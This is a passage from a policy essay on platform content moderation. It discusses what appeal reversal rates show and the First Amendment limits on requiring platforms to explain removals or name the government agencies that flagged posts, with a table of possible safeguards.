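Suppose a platform removes 1 million posts, users appeal 20,000 removals and reviewers correctly reverse 8,000. The reversal rate is 40 percent, but the platform's true error rate could be 0.8 percent if every user with a wrongly removed post appealed, or 40 percent if the appealed posts are typical of all removals. A low reversal rate is also ambiguous, since it could reflect accurate removals or reviewers who reject appeals regardless of merit.

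Out-of-court figures can also mislead. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, received more than 14,000 disputes over suspended accounts, according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. Platforms supplied enough material for it to review fewer than 150 in full. More than 7,300 ended in default decisions for the user because the platform sent nothing within 30 days. Counting those defaults as reversals would put users' success rate at 98 percent or more, but that rate would mainly measure how often platforms ignored the process.

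Reversal rates work better for identifying specific problems. When users win almost every appeal over the same cartoon, it shouldn't be in the bank of images marked for automatic removal. A platform could also calculate the rate for each government agency. If users won 60 percent of appeals against removals requested by one agency and 5 percent against those requested by another, the first agency's requests would deserve much closer review.

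### Compelled explanations and the First Amendment

A US law requiring platforms to provide statements of reasons would face an obstacle that the EU doesn't have, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them.

The Florida and Texas laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* required platforms to explain individual removals, and the Texas law also required them to offer an appeal. Florida's law required a "thorough rationale" and an account of how the platform became aware of the post, presumably including any flag from a government agency. *Transparency as a Regulatory Duty* (Sylvain, 2026) recounts that the Eleventh Circuit found Florida's explanation requirement unduly burdensome, while the Fifth Circuit accepted the Texas version. Florida's law carried damages of up to $100,000 per claim, so a platform that removed millions of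 posts would have had a strong reason to stop moderating.

Both courts drew on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). In that case, a lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure. Under *Zauderer*, a state may make advertisers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" details of their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

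In *Moody*, the Supreme Court sent both laws back without ruling on their explanation requirements. It told the lower courts only to ask whether those requirements unduly burden expression. Sylvain sees strong signs that the Court would strike them down, and that may be right. Justice Thomas has suggested reconsidering *Zauderer*. If the Court dropped that case's relatively lenient test, required notices would be harder to defend.

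In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring large platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that the reports were not commercial speech and that they made companies take positions on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce those requirements.

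A notice rule limited to government requests would be easier to defend. A notice such as "The relief agency reported this post at 4:11 p.m." states a fact, and doesn't require the platform to justify its decision or define misinformation. The rule would also apply to far fewer removals than Florida's did. A platform could object that naming the agency implies that it obeyed the agency, but letting the platform add its own comment would answer that objection. A court might still decide that *Zauderer* doesn't apply to moderation notices at all.

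### What Congress could require

The Santa Clara Principles were not intended as a template for regulation. EFF warns lawmakers against mandating automated moderation, directly or in effect, and against dictating platforms' design choices to favor or disfavor particular expression. The joint declaration, by contrast, calls on governments to impose "meaningful transparency requirements" on companies. The table shows how American law probably treats each safeguard.

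| Safeguard | Could a platform adopt it alone? | Could Congress require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials identify themselves and give evidence | Yes, in its special channels | Yes for federal officials, by regulating them directly |
| Human sign-off or a hold before removal | Yes, unless a legal deadline is too short | Doubtful, because it would control how a company edits |
| Notice naming the agency | Yes, unless a law requires secrecy | Perhaps, as a short factual statement |
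| Detailed explanation of every removal | Yes | Doubtful at the volume of large platforms |
| Appeal decided by a person | Yes | Unsettled |
| Log of government requests | Yes | Probably, since keeping a record isn't the same as publishing it |
| Outside audit and researcher access | Yes | Perhaps, if the law doesn't make companies discuss controversial categories |

Congress has the most freedom in the first row, because those requirements don't compel a platform to say anything. It can order federal employees to use an official channel and give evidence, and require their agency to tell the user about the request.

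States have less freedom than Congress to require notice. Sylvain describes a federal judge's 2025 ruling that Section 230 blocked a California law on election deepfakes. A company could raise the same defense against a state notice law, but Congress could write an exception into Section 230 for a federal notice requirement.

Sylvain generally favors giving enforcement to agencies, but warns that broadly worded powers let agencies threaten protected speech. If the FTC could fine platforms for inadequate notices, a platform would have another reason to worry about refusing the FTC's own requests. A narrow law with fixed penalties, or one that lets users sue, would give the agency less leverage.

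Platforms could adopt nearly everything in the table voluntarily, but a company that named government agencies in its notices would risk annoying them while its competitors stayed quiet. A legal duty would remove much of that risk, because the company could tell an angry official that it had no choice.
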